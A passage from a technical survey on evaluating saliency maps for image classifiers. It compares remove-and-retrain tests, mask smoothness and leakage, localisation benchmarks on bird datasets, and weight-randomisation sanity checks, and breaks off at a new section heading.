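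$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X) .$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between source and map for a given photograph. It measures, in bits, how much the map reduces uncertainty about which network and method produced it. Blurring cannot increase this amount.

The ROAR score depends on a different quantity, $I(X'; Y)$, the information that the altered photographs $X'$ contain about the class $Y$. The less they contain, the lower the accuracy after retraining and the better the score. Blurring the map can lower this quantity without violating the inequality, so the score can improve while the information about the network shrinks.

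Song and colleagues prove this with a two-feature example. Each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the first feature. There are two equally likely networks, A and B. The map for network A is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher, and the map for network B is (1, 2). ROAR removes the higher-ranked feature and trains a new network on the other.

The processing step replaces the first value with the sum of both, and the second with that sum minus a small amount, say 0.1. The sum is 3 for both networks, so the result is (3, 2.9) for both.

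| Map | Feature removed | Accuracy of a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, original (2, 1) | first | 50% |
| Network B, original (1, 2) | second | 100% |
| Either network, processed (3, 2.9) | first | 50% |

Average accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, which is an improvement under ROAR. But the processed map is identical for both networks, so it provides no information about either. If network B relies on the second feature, its processed map is also wrong.

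The example works because the processing happens to favour the feature that contains the label. Subtracting 0.1 from the first value instead would make ROAR always remove the second feature, and accuracy would rise to 100%. So the proof shows that a less informative map can score better, but not how often this happens with real maps.

The inequality also does not account for how easy the information is to use. Multiplying a map by −1 loses no information, yet it reverses the ranking and could turn a very poor ROAR score into a very good one. Squaring is a more realistic example. It discards the sign of each pixel's score, but it improved the basic methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. Blurring might similarly improve a ranking by averaging out noise, so a better score after blurring does not prove bias on its own. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contain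 no information about a network that processing could bring out.

### Blurring and total variation

Song and colleagues tested real maps on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They filtered nine kinds of map, including baselines, in two ways. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel blurs the map slightly, and a maximum filter replaces each value with the largest in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. With three datasets and removal levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, this gave 81 comparisons for each filter.

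The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the maximum filter in 74. Each comparison uses averages over five runs, and the counts include very small differences. The comparisons also aren't independent, since the three removal levels use the same maps. Still, the direction of the change is remarkably consistent, given that neither filter depends on the network.

The filters helped most on CUB-200, even though one pixel is a much smaller part of a bird photograph than of a 32 × 32 image. This may be because thresholding a pixel map of a large photograph leaves many isolated points, which even a slight blur joins into clumps.

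To measure how blurry a mask is, Song and colleagues use its total variation. They don't print a formula, but a common one adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(m) = \sum_{i,j} |m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}| ,$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is 1 if the mask removes the pixel and 0 if it keeps it. The result is the length of the mask's boundary inside the image, counted in pixel sides. On a grid of 4 × 4 pixels, a mask that removes the left half has a total variation of 4. A chessboard pattern removes just as many pixels but has a total variation of 24, because every pixel differs from all its neighbours. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a random half of the pixels has a total variation of about 50,000, roughly 80 times that of a square with the same area.

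Song and colleagues then plotted accuracy after retraining against total variation for the unprocessed maps and fitted a straight line at each removal level. The share of the differences in accuracy that the line accounted for ($R^2$) was 0.90 to 0.92 on CUB-200, 0.90 to 0.95 on SVHN and 0.82 to 0.85 on CIFAR-10. One could therefore have predicted most of the ROAR ranking from the blurriness of the masks alone.

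Each line is fitted to a small number of methods, and a correlation can't show causation. The methods with smooth maps may also be better at finding important regions. The position of the removed region matters too, and total variation doesn't capture it, since discs of equal size have boundaries of equal length wherever they lie. In the SWAG study's deletion test on birds, removing a disc at the centre of the photograph did far more damage than removing one around a random point. The evidence for a bias towards blurry masks is the combination of the correlation, the filters and the random rectangles.

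Grad-CAM was the exception, as neither filter consistently affected its score on any dataset or at any removal level. Its maps already come from a coarse grid, so blurring by one pixel hardly changes the mask. This fits the explanation, since the score stayed much the same where the filters couldn't change the shape. Grad-CAM therefore gets the benefit of a smooth mask without the extra processing step that a pixel method needs.

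### A rival map that caught up with Grad-CAM

An earlier experiment produced similar evidence. In 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* introduced InputIBA, which adds noise to the photograph and searches for a mask that lets through only what the network needs for its prediction. The resulting maps are as detailed as the photograph, unlike those of Grad-CAM.

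In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA did well, but slightly worse than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that looks for a smooth mask over the region that supports the prediction. The researchers suspected that the other two did better because their maps were smooth, so they smoothed the InputIBA maps and repeated the test. InputIBA then performed about as well as both.

On ImageNet with a fixed VGG16, the unsmoothed InputIBA maps beat Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion. The reversal under retraining is what one would expect if retraining rewards smooth masks more than the fixed-network tests do, but the datasets and networks also differ. The paper shows the effect of smoothing only as curves, for one method on tiny images. The original gap was also narrow, so smoothing might not close a large one, such as the gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients in the same test.

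### Reading the class from the mask's outline

The hole left by removing pixels can also reveal the class. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The object disappears from every image, but a new network can still learn the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score even though it marks the object perfectly.

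Rong and colleagues call this class information leakage. Writing $M$ for the mask, $x'$ for the altered image and $C$ for the class, they divide the information that ROAR measures into three terms:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x') .$$

The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is the information the altered image gives about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives alone. The third is what the mask would add once the altered image has been seen. If the hole is plainly visible, the image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and the leak from the mask counts in full. In the left-or-right example the terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the altered image fully identifies the class. If the tester could hide the hole perfectly, the terms would be 0, 1 and 1 bits, so the last two would cancel and a new network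 would have to guess.

To test how much real masks reveal about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Detailed masks apparently show an object's shape well enough for a network to classify it.

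Leakage raises accuracy after retraining, so it counts against a map under ROAR. It probably lowers the scores of detailed pixel maps most, because the smooth regions in a class activation map can't trace a bird's outline. That would give the CAM family an advantage beyond the one from smooth shapes. However, Rong and colleagues tested only integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and their averaged versions, so the size of the leak from class activation maps and superpixels is unknown.

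Their remedy, ROAD, fills the removed pixels less noticeably. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the side neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing, the software solves the equations for all of them at once. It also adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise exact averages.

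Changing how the removed pixels were filled changed the ranking of the methods. With a fixed colour, SmoothGrad on integrated gradients was the worst of four versions of integrated gradients when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were the two worst. Those two had clearly done best in Hooker and colleagues' experiment on larger photographs, although on CIFAR-10 they didn't lead even with a fixed colour. Across all eight methods that Rong and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two orders of removal rose from −0.01 with the fixed colour to 0.61 with the new filling.

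With this filling, retraining hardly affected the ranking. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. The final version of ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests a fixed network with the less conspicuous filling. Skipping retraining cuts the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

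ROAD addresses leakage but not the advantage of compact masks, and it may strengthen that advantage. Averaging neighbours restores an isolated pixel almost exactly, because adjacent pixels are similar. In the middle of a large hole, it produces only a smooth transition between the edges, which doesn't restore the bird's eye. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues' Gaussian filter improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and their maximum filter did so in 76. Large holes may also remain easier to spot after filling. Rong and colleagues tested how noticeable the filling was on randomly chosen pixels, not compact regions.

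Training the new network on masks that are unrelated to the class also prevents leakage. F-Fidelity does this with random masks, as does an earlier test, Eval-X, which hides each pixel with a probability of 50% during training.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. If two images still differ clearly in one pixel, a network can tell them apart, so accuracy falls only after every such pixel is gone. ROAR therefore can't distinguish between two maps that rank the same informative pixels in different orders. GOAR instead subtracts the map from the image in increasing amounts. It then uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noisy pictures into realistic ones, to remove the unnatural traces this leaves.

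GOAR doesn't help much in comparing the three families. Subtracting a gradient map shifts the image in a direction that should lower the class score, but a CAM shows only where the evidence is, so subtracting it would just darken that part of the photograph. Park and colleagues compared pixel attribution methods and SHAP, and their image datasets were all small.

### Which comparisons had controls of a similar shape

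These findings affect some published comparisons more than others. If a method beats a control that removes a similarly shaped region, shape can't explain much of its lead. The table lists the main retraining results on this basis.

| Comparison | Control of similar shape |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad against random pixels (Hooker and colleagues) | none |
| Grad-CAM against basic pixel methods (Khakzar and colleagues) | none |
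| CAM and FAM against random maps (Kenny and colleagues) | the random maps themselves |
| CAM against superpixels (Kenny and colleagues) | for CAM only |
| Grad-CAM against a central disc (Hartley and colleagues) | the disc itself |
| SWAG against Grad-CAM (Hartley and colleagues) | for Grad-CAM only |

Hooker and colleagues' controls, random pixels and edges, both remove scattered pixels. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad-Squared beat random pixels by 26 points at 90% removal. On CUB-200, Song and colleagues' rectangle beat them by 57 points. The datasets and training differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but shape and a central position might be enough to produce a 26-point lead. They might also explain Khakzar and colleagues' result for Grad-CAM.

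The random maps that Kenny and colleagues used are smooth like CAM's, yet hiding CAM's regions did more damage, so smoothness alone doesn't explain CAM's result. However, the maps are only loosely matched for smoothness, because the study didn't measure total variation. A random coarse grid is likely to have several bright spots, some near the border, while a CAM often has a single blob over the bird. CAM's mask could therefore be more compact as well as better placed.

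Hartley and colleagues' central disc is a stricter control because it is about as compact as a mask can be and covers where the animal usually is. Grad-CAM beat the disc on both birds and dogs, which is good evidence that its maps contain information beyond a smooth shape and a central position.

On dogs, guided backpropagation did worse than the disc, although SWAG used its pixel scores to get the best result there. A scattered mask can apparently outweigh the benefit of more informative pixel scores.

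SWAG's lead over Grad-CAM is harder to judge, because the shape of its masks could have lowered or raised its score. Its patches are about 13 pixels wide, so its masks probably have longer boundaries than Grad-CAM's blobs. If smoother masks always score better, this put SWAG at a disadvantage. But Song and colleagues compared only single pixels with one large rectangle, and patches of intermediate size could be the most damaging shape. They may be large enough to remove an eye or a wing bar completely and small enough to cover every such detail on the bird. In Hartley and colleagues' deletion test, random scores averaged within patches did more damage than a disc around a random point.

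Kenny and colleagues' comparison of CAM with superpixels matches the masks' areas but not their shapes. The difference in scale is small, since the 30 superpixels in each photograph average about 41 pixels wide and a ResNet50 cell is 32 pixels wide. The outlines differ more, because superpixels follow the edges of the bird. Under ROAR, leakage from these outlines would make superpixels look worse. With intact test photographs, which Kenny and colleagues apparently used, it could make them look better, because a network that learned to rely on the outlines during fine-tuning would make more mistakes on images without them. If so, CAM outperformed superpixels despite the leakage, but the study has no control that can confirm this.

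A fair test would give each method its own control masks, with the same area and a similar shape, that don't depend on what the network uses in that photograph. For a superpixel method, these could be randomly chosen patches from the same segmentation. For CAM or a pixel method, they could come from the map for another photograph, chosen without regard to its class. That map would have the method's typical smoothness and tendency towards the centre, but it wouldn't be based on the image being masked.

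The tester would then compare how far each method improves on its own control. Suppose accuracy after retraining is 30% with CAM and 45% with its control, which uses CAMs from other photographs, compared with 55% for a pixel method and 75% for its control. ROAR would rank CAM first because its accuracy is lower. But the pixel method improves on its control by 20 points and CAM by only 15, so the pixel method's scores seem to add more after accounting for shape. With Hartley and colleagues' design, this control would require another 25 training runs per method.

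Song and colleagues recommend the easier step of reporting total variation next to every ROAR score. Readers could then see which comparisons involve masks of very different shapes, but not how much of a method's lead to subtract for shape. A tester could also blur all the maps to the same total variation before making the masks. That would remove the advantage of smooth maps, but it would also erase correct fine detail, such as a thin eye stripe that only a pixel method had found.

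## Tests against annotated birds, bird parts and object boxes

Comparing a map with a person's annotation doesn't require altering the images, so no removed regions can confuse the network or reveal the class. Each photograph only needs a box, an outline or a marked body part, although a map may match one of these well and another badly.

### Overlap measures and the pointing game

To compare a map with a box, the tester keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws the tightest box around the region they form, and computes the intersection over union:

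$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|},$$

where $P$ is the box from the map and $B$ the annotated one. The value is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and a box usually counts as correct from 0.5 upwards. Suppose a woodpecker's box measures 100 × 100 pixels. A predicted box of 80 × 90 pixels inside it has an IoU of 0.72 and passes. A box of 30 × 40 pixels around the head has an IoU of 0.12 and fails.

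An outline allows a finer comparison. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the bird, and recall is the share of the bird's pixels that the map selects. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of such pairs, and average precision combines them:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

This measure depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so it requires no threshold. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the fraction of the image that the object fills.

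The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel is on the bird, so the map that marks only the woodpecker's head fails the box test but passes the pointing game. This makes it fairer to maps of small details, but it ignores the rest of the map. It also has a high chance level, because if an object fills half the photograph, a random pixel will land on it half the time.

### Evidence outside the object

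Even a perfect map of the evidence can fail to outline the object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* for an idealised map that gives each patch of a photograph the exact probability of the class given that patch. A threshold on this map can separate the object from the background only if every object patch is at least as strong evidence for the class as every background patch.

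Their example is a duck on a lake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of photographs show ducks. In those, 40% of the patches are water and 2% are duck feet. In the others, 5% are water and 1% are similar feet. A water patch then has a 47% chance of coming from a duck photograph, but a patch of feet has only an 18% chance. Any probability threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

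Changing the data can solve this problem, but changing the map can't. If 40% of the patches in the other photographs were also water, the probability of "duck" given water would fall to 10%, and a threshold between 10% and 18% would keep the feet and drop the lake. Choe and colleagues therefore suggest adding photographs that show the typical background without the object. But a map that highlights the lake may correctly show what the network relies on, as with the uniforms in the "pickelhaube" photographs.

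Choe and colleagues suspect that because CUB-200 has no photographs without birds, networks trained on it rely only on parts of the bird.

### CAM and its successors under equal tuning

Researchers who wanted object boxes treated CAM's focus on small parts as a defect. Several methods from 2017 to 2019 kept CAM but changed the training to spread the map over the whole object. Hide-and-Seek drops random patches from the training images, and CutMix pastes patches from one image into another. ACoL and ADL erase the regions that already score highest, so that the network has to use others. SPG trains extra branches on rough foreground masks derived from its own activations. According to the published results, the share of photographs with both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB-200 and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

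Choe and colleagues doubted these gains because the methods had used different amounts of annotation to choose their settings. They tuned every method on the same annotated photographs (10 per class for ImageNet and about 5 per species for CUB-200), trying 30 random settings for each method on each of three CNNs. They scored each method at its best threshold and used the map for the correct class, so that classification errors wouldn't affect the score.

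*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, repeats the comparison. The table gives averages over the three networks in per cent, with the successors' scores shown as differences from CAM. The conference version measures the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The journal version averages that share over thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for ImageNet, and uses average precision against outlines for CUB-200.

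| Method | ImageNet, conference | CUB-200, conference | ImageNet, journal | CUB-200, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −5.5 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Blob at the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 55.9 |
| Network trained on the tuning annotations | 66.3 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 85.0 |

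None of the successors clearly beats CAM. The two gains on birds in the conference version became losses in the journal version, which changed both the measure and when in training the networks were scored. The conference version scored networks at the stage that gave the best boxes, often before training had settled. Choe and colleagues later decided that these early peaks were mostly noise and scored the final networks instead.

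The last two rows show that box accuracy reveals little about what a classifier relies on. Placing a blob at the centre of every photograph, without using a network, gets 59.7% of the bird boxes right, only 9 points fewer than CAM. The best score, 92.0%, comes from a network that Choe and colleagues trained directly on the annotated tuning photographs. That network has no connection to the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's decisions.

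In the journal version's tests on CUB-200, the network that classified birds least accurately produced the best CAM maps of whole birds. This was a VGG network, which classified 50.1% of the birds correctly and whose maps had an average precision of 75.4%. An Inception network classified 70.7% correctly, with an average precision of 70.4%, and a ResNet50 classified 71.5% correctly, with an average precision of 66.6%.

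These scores also depend on having some annotated photographs. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localisation on both datasets became significantly worse when they chose the network using class labels alone and the threshold using only the image. Using automatically generated boxes recovered most of the lost accuracy. A user with neither annotated nor generated boxes should expect CAM to localise objects less accurately than the table shows.

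### Gradient maps on everyday objects

The conference version left out pixel attribution. The journal version includes it, but only on OpenImages, a photograph collection from which Choe and colleagues took 100 classes of outlined everyday objects. They computed the gradient maps on the same trained networks as the CAMs.

CAM had the highest average precision, at 60.5%. Integrated gradients came second with 57.5%, followed by plain gradients with 54.8% and guided backpropagation with 54.2%. The central blob scored 46.7%. Adding SmoothGrad to plain gradients lowered their score, to 44.4% according to the paper's table but 49.6% according to its text.

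CAM's lead over integrated gradients was 6.3 points with the Inception network but only 0.6 with VGG. Choe and colleagues blurred the gradient maps heavily because this improved the maps' scores on the tuning photographs. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't explain CAM's lead. But blurring also removes any fine detail in the gradient maps, so we can't tell from this test whether pixel attribution is better at locating small parts.

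### Pairs of species that differ in a few parts

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, by Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), tests attribution on small parts directly. (This Kim is not the author of Spectral Integrated Gradients.) It uses the 312 attributes that annotators recorded for CUB-200, such as "black crown". If only one of two species has an attribute, a network should find the difference between them in the body part that attribute describes. The fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, for example, differ in the head and the wing. Kim and colleagues used all 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three of seven body parts, and made masks from the marked positions of the differing parts.

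For each photograph, they computed a map for each of the two species and took the absolute difference between the maps, which should remove features the species share. They then measured the difference map's average precision against the mask.

They also introduced a new method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), which changes the last layers of the CNN. One branch estimates for each cell $z$ of the grid the probability $p(z \mid x)$ that it contains the decisive cue in photograph $x$. Another gives each cell its own class probabilities, $p(y \mid x, z)$. The network's prediction is the sum over all cells,

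$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x),$$

and the map for a class shows each cell's term in this sum. As in the later CAPE, the values add up to the class's probability.

For example, suppose one cell has a 70% probability of containing the cue but fits species A and B equally well, while a second has a 30% probability and favours A by 90% to 10%. The map for A then has values of 0.35 and 0.27 in the two cells, and the map for B has 0.35 and 0.03. Subtracting B's map from A's gives zero in the first cell and 0.24 in the second, so only the cell that separates the species remains.

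The network gets no labels for the cue's location during training, so Kim and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, maximum likelihood, raises the total probability of the correct class. The second, expectation-maximisation, uses the network's current estimate of the location as a target. If A is the correct species in the example, the two cells contribute 56% and 44% of its total probability of 0.62, and the training objective weights them in that proportion.

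The table shows the average precision for pairs that differ in one part and for all 191 pairs, in per cent.

| Method | One differing part | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Variance of gradients | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| CALM, maximum likelihood | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| CALM, expectation-maximisation | 30.4 | 34.3 |

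CAM clearly beats the gradient methods even on small parts, where its coarse map should be a handicap. This is some of the most direct evidence in its favour for fine-grained bird classification, although the gradient maps were again blurred. The test has no random baseline, so the lowest scores could be close to chance. Neither this test nor those by Choe and colleagues include a superpixel method.

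The masks mark where the annotators say the species differ, but a network could also tell a cormorant from a crow by the water in the background.

CALM's advantage over CAM is also hard to attribute to the maps alone, because CALM, like CAPE, is a new classifier. Its maps may be more accurate, or the new network may rely more on the annotated parts. When trained with expectation-maximisation, CALM had a classification accuracy of 71.8% on CUB-200, slightly above the ordinary network's 70.6%, but on ImageNet it reached only 70.4%, compared with the ordinary network's 74.5%. When trained with maximum likelihood, its accuracy on CUB-200 was only 59.6%.

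Kim and colleagues also ran a fixed-network test called remove-and-classify. They blurred the highest-ranked pixels and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after blurring the same number of random pixels. A lower ratio is better. The two versions of CALM did best on CUB-200 and OpenImages. The version trained with expectation-maximisation had a ratio close to zero on both datasets when they blurred between 10% and 50% of the pixels. It also came first on ImageNet, but by a smaller margin.

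A ratio near zero after blurring a tenth of a bird photograph shows that the map marked something essential to the CALM network. It could also mean that this network depends on fewer cells than an ordinary CNN and so is easier to disrupt. The random baseline is also weak, because blurring an isolated pixel hardly changes its value.

### Better at parts, worse at whole birds

Kim and colleagues used the protocol of Choe and colleagues to score the same methods against boxes drawn around the birds. They also summed the maps of all 200 species. The table shows these results beside those for differing parts, all in per cent.

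| Method | Differing parts | Bird boxes | Bird boxes, all species added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 29.6 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| CALM, maximum likelihood | 27.3 | 61.3 | 68.0 |
| CALM, expectation-maximisation | 34.3 | 52.5 | 65.4 |

The version of CALM that is best at finding the differing parts is the worst at finding the bird. The box scores are averages over three networks, while the parts test used only ResNet50. On ResNet50 alone, the box gap is smaller, but CAM still scores higher, at 63.0% against 60.3% for CALM. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the gap, because each method was scored at its own best threshold.

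In CALM, summing the maps over all species gives $p(z \mid x)$, the probability that a cell contains a cue for any species. This summed map matches the bird boxes much better than the map for the correct species does. Selecting a method by its box score would therefore favor the summed map, even though it is the same whichever species the network predicts and so can't show why the network predicted one species over another.

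The conflict is weaker where classes differ more. On ImageNet, CALM with expectation-maximisation and CAM scored almost the same on boxes, at 62.5% and 62.4%. On OpenImages, which shows everyday objects, CALM had a higher average precision than CAM, 62.7% against 60.0%. The whole object can distinguish such classes. Kim and colleagues also looked at ImageNet's 116 classes of dogs and their relatives, which are harder to tell apart. For an Afghan hound, the map for the breed missed part of the dog. The sum of the maps for all 116 classes covered the dog, and the sum for all 1,000 classes began to include the background.

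### A 2026 comparison on a newer CNN

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) compares a new kind of map with three CAM-family methods on ConvNeXt-Base, a more modern CNN than the ResNets and VGGs used in most of these tests.

The method sends each feature map of the last layer backwards through the frozen network to turn it into an image. Small trained corrections rescale the signal between stages so that these images together resemble the original photograph. Shu then multiplies each image by the class's output weight, adds the results, and uses the strength of the sum at each pixel as the map.

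Most of the focus on the bird comes from this last addition. In one analysis on CUB-200, the images with positive weights and those with negative weights each had 42.5% of their energy on the bird, while their sum had 72.2%. According to Shu, both groups contain the same background, which largely cancels out in the sum, while the details that matter for the class remain.

The table gives the results on CUB-200 in per cent. Overlap is the IoU between the bird's outline and the part of the map above a threshold.

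| Method | Overlap | Average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 34.5 | 66.4 | 70.5 |
| Score-CAM | 57.6 | 64.7 | 54.4 |
| Adjoint inversion | 31.9 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

The new method has the best pointing score but the worst overlap, and Score-CAM has the reverse. The new method also leads on deletion, with an area of 0.164 against 0.409 for the next best method, and on insertion, by about 0.13. Shu concludes that the new method picks out details that influence the decision, such as edges and small parts, while Score-CAM covers more of the bird.

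The fine structure of the maps may have helped on the deletion test, but probably not on the insertion test. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on birds, scattered gradient maps did worst on insertion.

The contrast between the two goals is less clear here than with CALM. The new method has the highest average precision, which also measures how well a map matches the whole outline. Its ranking of the pixels therefore fits the bird well, and its overlap could be low because few pixels pass the threshold. Choe and colleagues warned about this problem with fixed thresholds.

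Shu tests his own method but does not compare it with gradient or superpixel methods, and the CAM methods did surprisingly badly. According to the paper, the animals fill roughly 40–55% of the photographs in CUB-200 and in a second dataset of cats and dogs, so choosing a pixel at random would score about that in the pointing game. Score-CAM's 54.4% on birds is within that range. On the cats and dogs, Grad-CAM scored only 37.9%, and even the new method reached 46.0%. Either the brightest points of these maps tend to miss the animal on this network, or the CAM methods were poorly suited to the set-up, in which case the new method's lead on birds is less impressive than it looks.

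## Proofs and controlled experiments on whether a map follows the network

A map can match the annotated bird and still misrepresent what the network relies on, and viewers may accept it because they would have looked at the bird themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias. Experimenters can avoid it by creating cases where they know in advance what a correct map should show. They can scramble a network's weights, cut its connections to part of the image, or train it on photographs with only one usable cue, and then check whether the maps are correct.

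### Scrambling the weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using an Inception network trained on ImageNet. They randomised its weights one block at a time, from the output layer back to the first, and compared each new map with the original. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

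Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, but not guided backpropagation maps or the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, but the correlation between the old and new rankings of signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

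There is some doubt about Grad-CAM's pass. On SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, its maps for the scrambled Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Two smooth maps may score as similar on SSIM even if their bright areas are in different places.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

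A one-layer network shows how a map can look sensible without any learning. It slides a 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform area, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so all the gradients are equal. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore produces a map of edges.

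These results cast doubt on SWAG, which did best under retraining on birds but takes its pixel scores from guided backpropagation. But guided gradients did much better than an edge filter in Hartley and colleagues' deletion test with identical patches, so they seem to contain more than edges. Running SWAG with guided gradients from a copy of the network with scrambled weights would show how much of SWAG's score depends on the learned weights.

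*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the images. In one experiment, each image contained a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation. In a photograph with a single object, a trained network and a random one may respond to the same edges.

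Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is right. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified change when the weights are scrambled. It suggests that scrambling may make the network's output less smooth and the gradients noisier, so a map could change just from the added noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after scrambling as a sign that its maps highlight what the model sees. That goes too far, because a program that drew random dots using the weights as its seed would also pass.

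### Grids of photographs and the choice of layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four ImageNet photographs into a 2 × 2 grid and asked each method to explain the class of one of them. Each photograph came from a different class, and the network had classified it with at least 99% confidence on its own. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the right photograph:

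$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{right photograph}} A^+_p}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+_p}.$$

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one 1.

Comparisons between Grad-CAM and pixel attribution are usually uneven, because Grad-CAM only has to explain the few operations after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients have to explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues therefore ran every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of a VGG11 and a ResNet18. (The follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), keeps this design.)

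When applied at the pixels, the gradient methods gave almost as much positive score to the wrong photographs as to the right one. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each value by its gradient, located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very badly at early layers. On this test, much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the layer where it is applied.

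On a network with global average pooling, the agreement at the last layer follows from the formulas. Gradient × input gives each cell

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k ,$$

which is CAM divided by the number of cells. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros give the same result, because the gradient stays constant along the path. A comparison of CAM with integrated gradients on an ordinary ResNet is therefore largely a comparison of the last layer with the pixels.

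The pixel maps also contain much of the same coarse information. When Rao and colleagues blurred the integrated gradients maps heavily, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a 448 × 448 image, the maps scored higher than Grad-CAM on VGG11. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they tended to do well on the same grids. But each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide, so losing fine detail doesn't lower a map's score on this test. In Choe and colleagues' test against object outlines, CAM still scored slightly higher than blurred integrated gradients.

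Blurring improved gradient × input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers and may scramble the signs of the contributions. When they added it to VGG11, blurring stopped helping there too.

The grid test also has a weakness, because all four photographs can affect the class score. If two of them show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the other breed, and a map that marks this fur would lose points despite being faithful.

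### Regions the network cannot use

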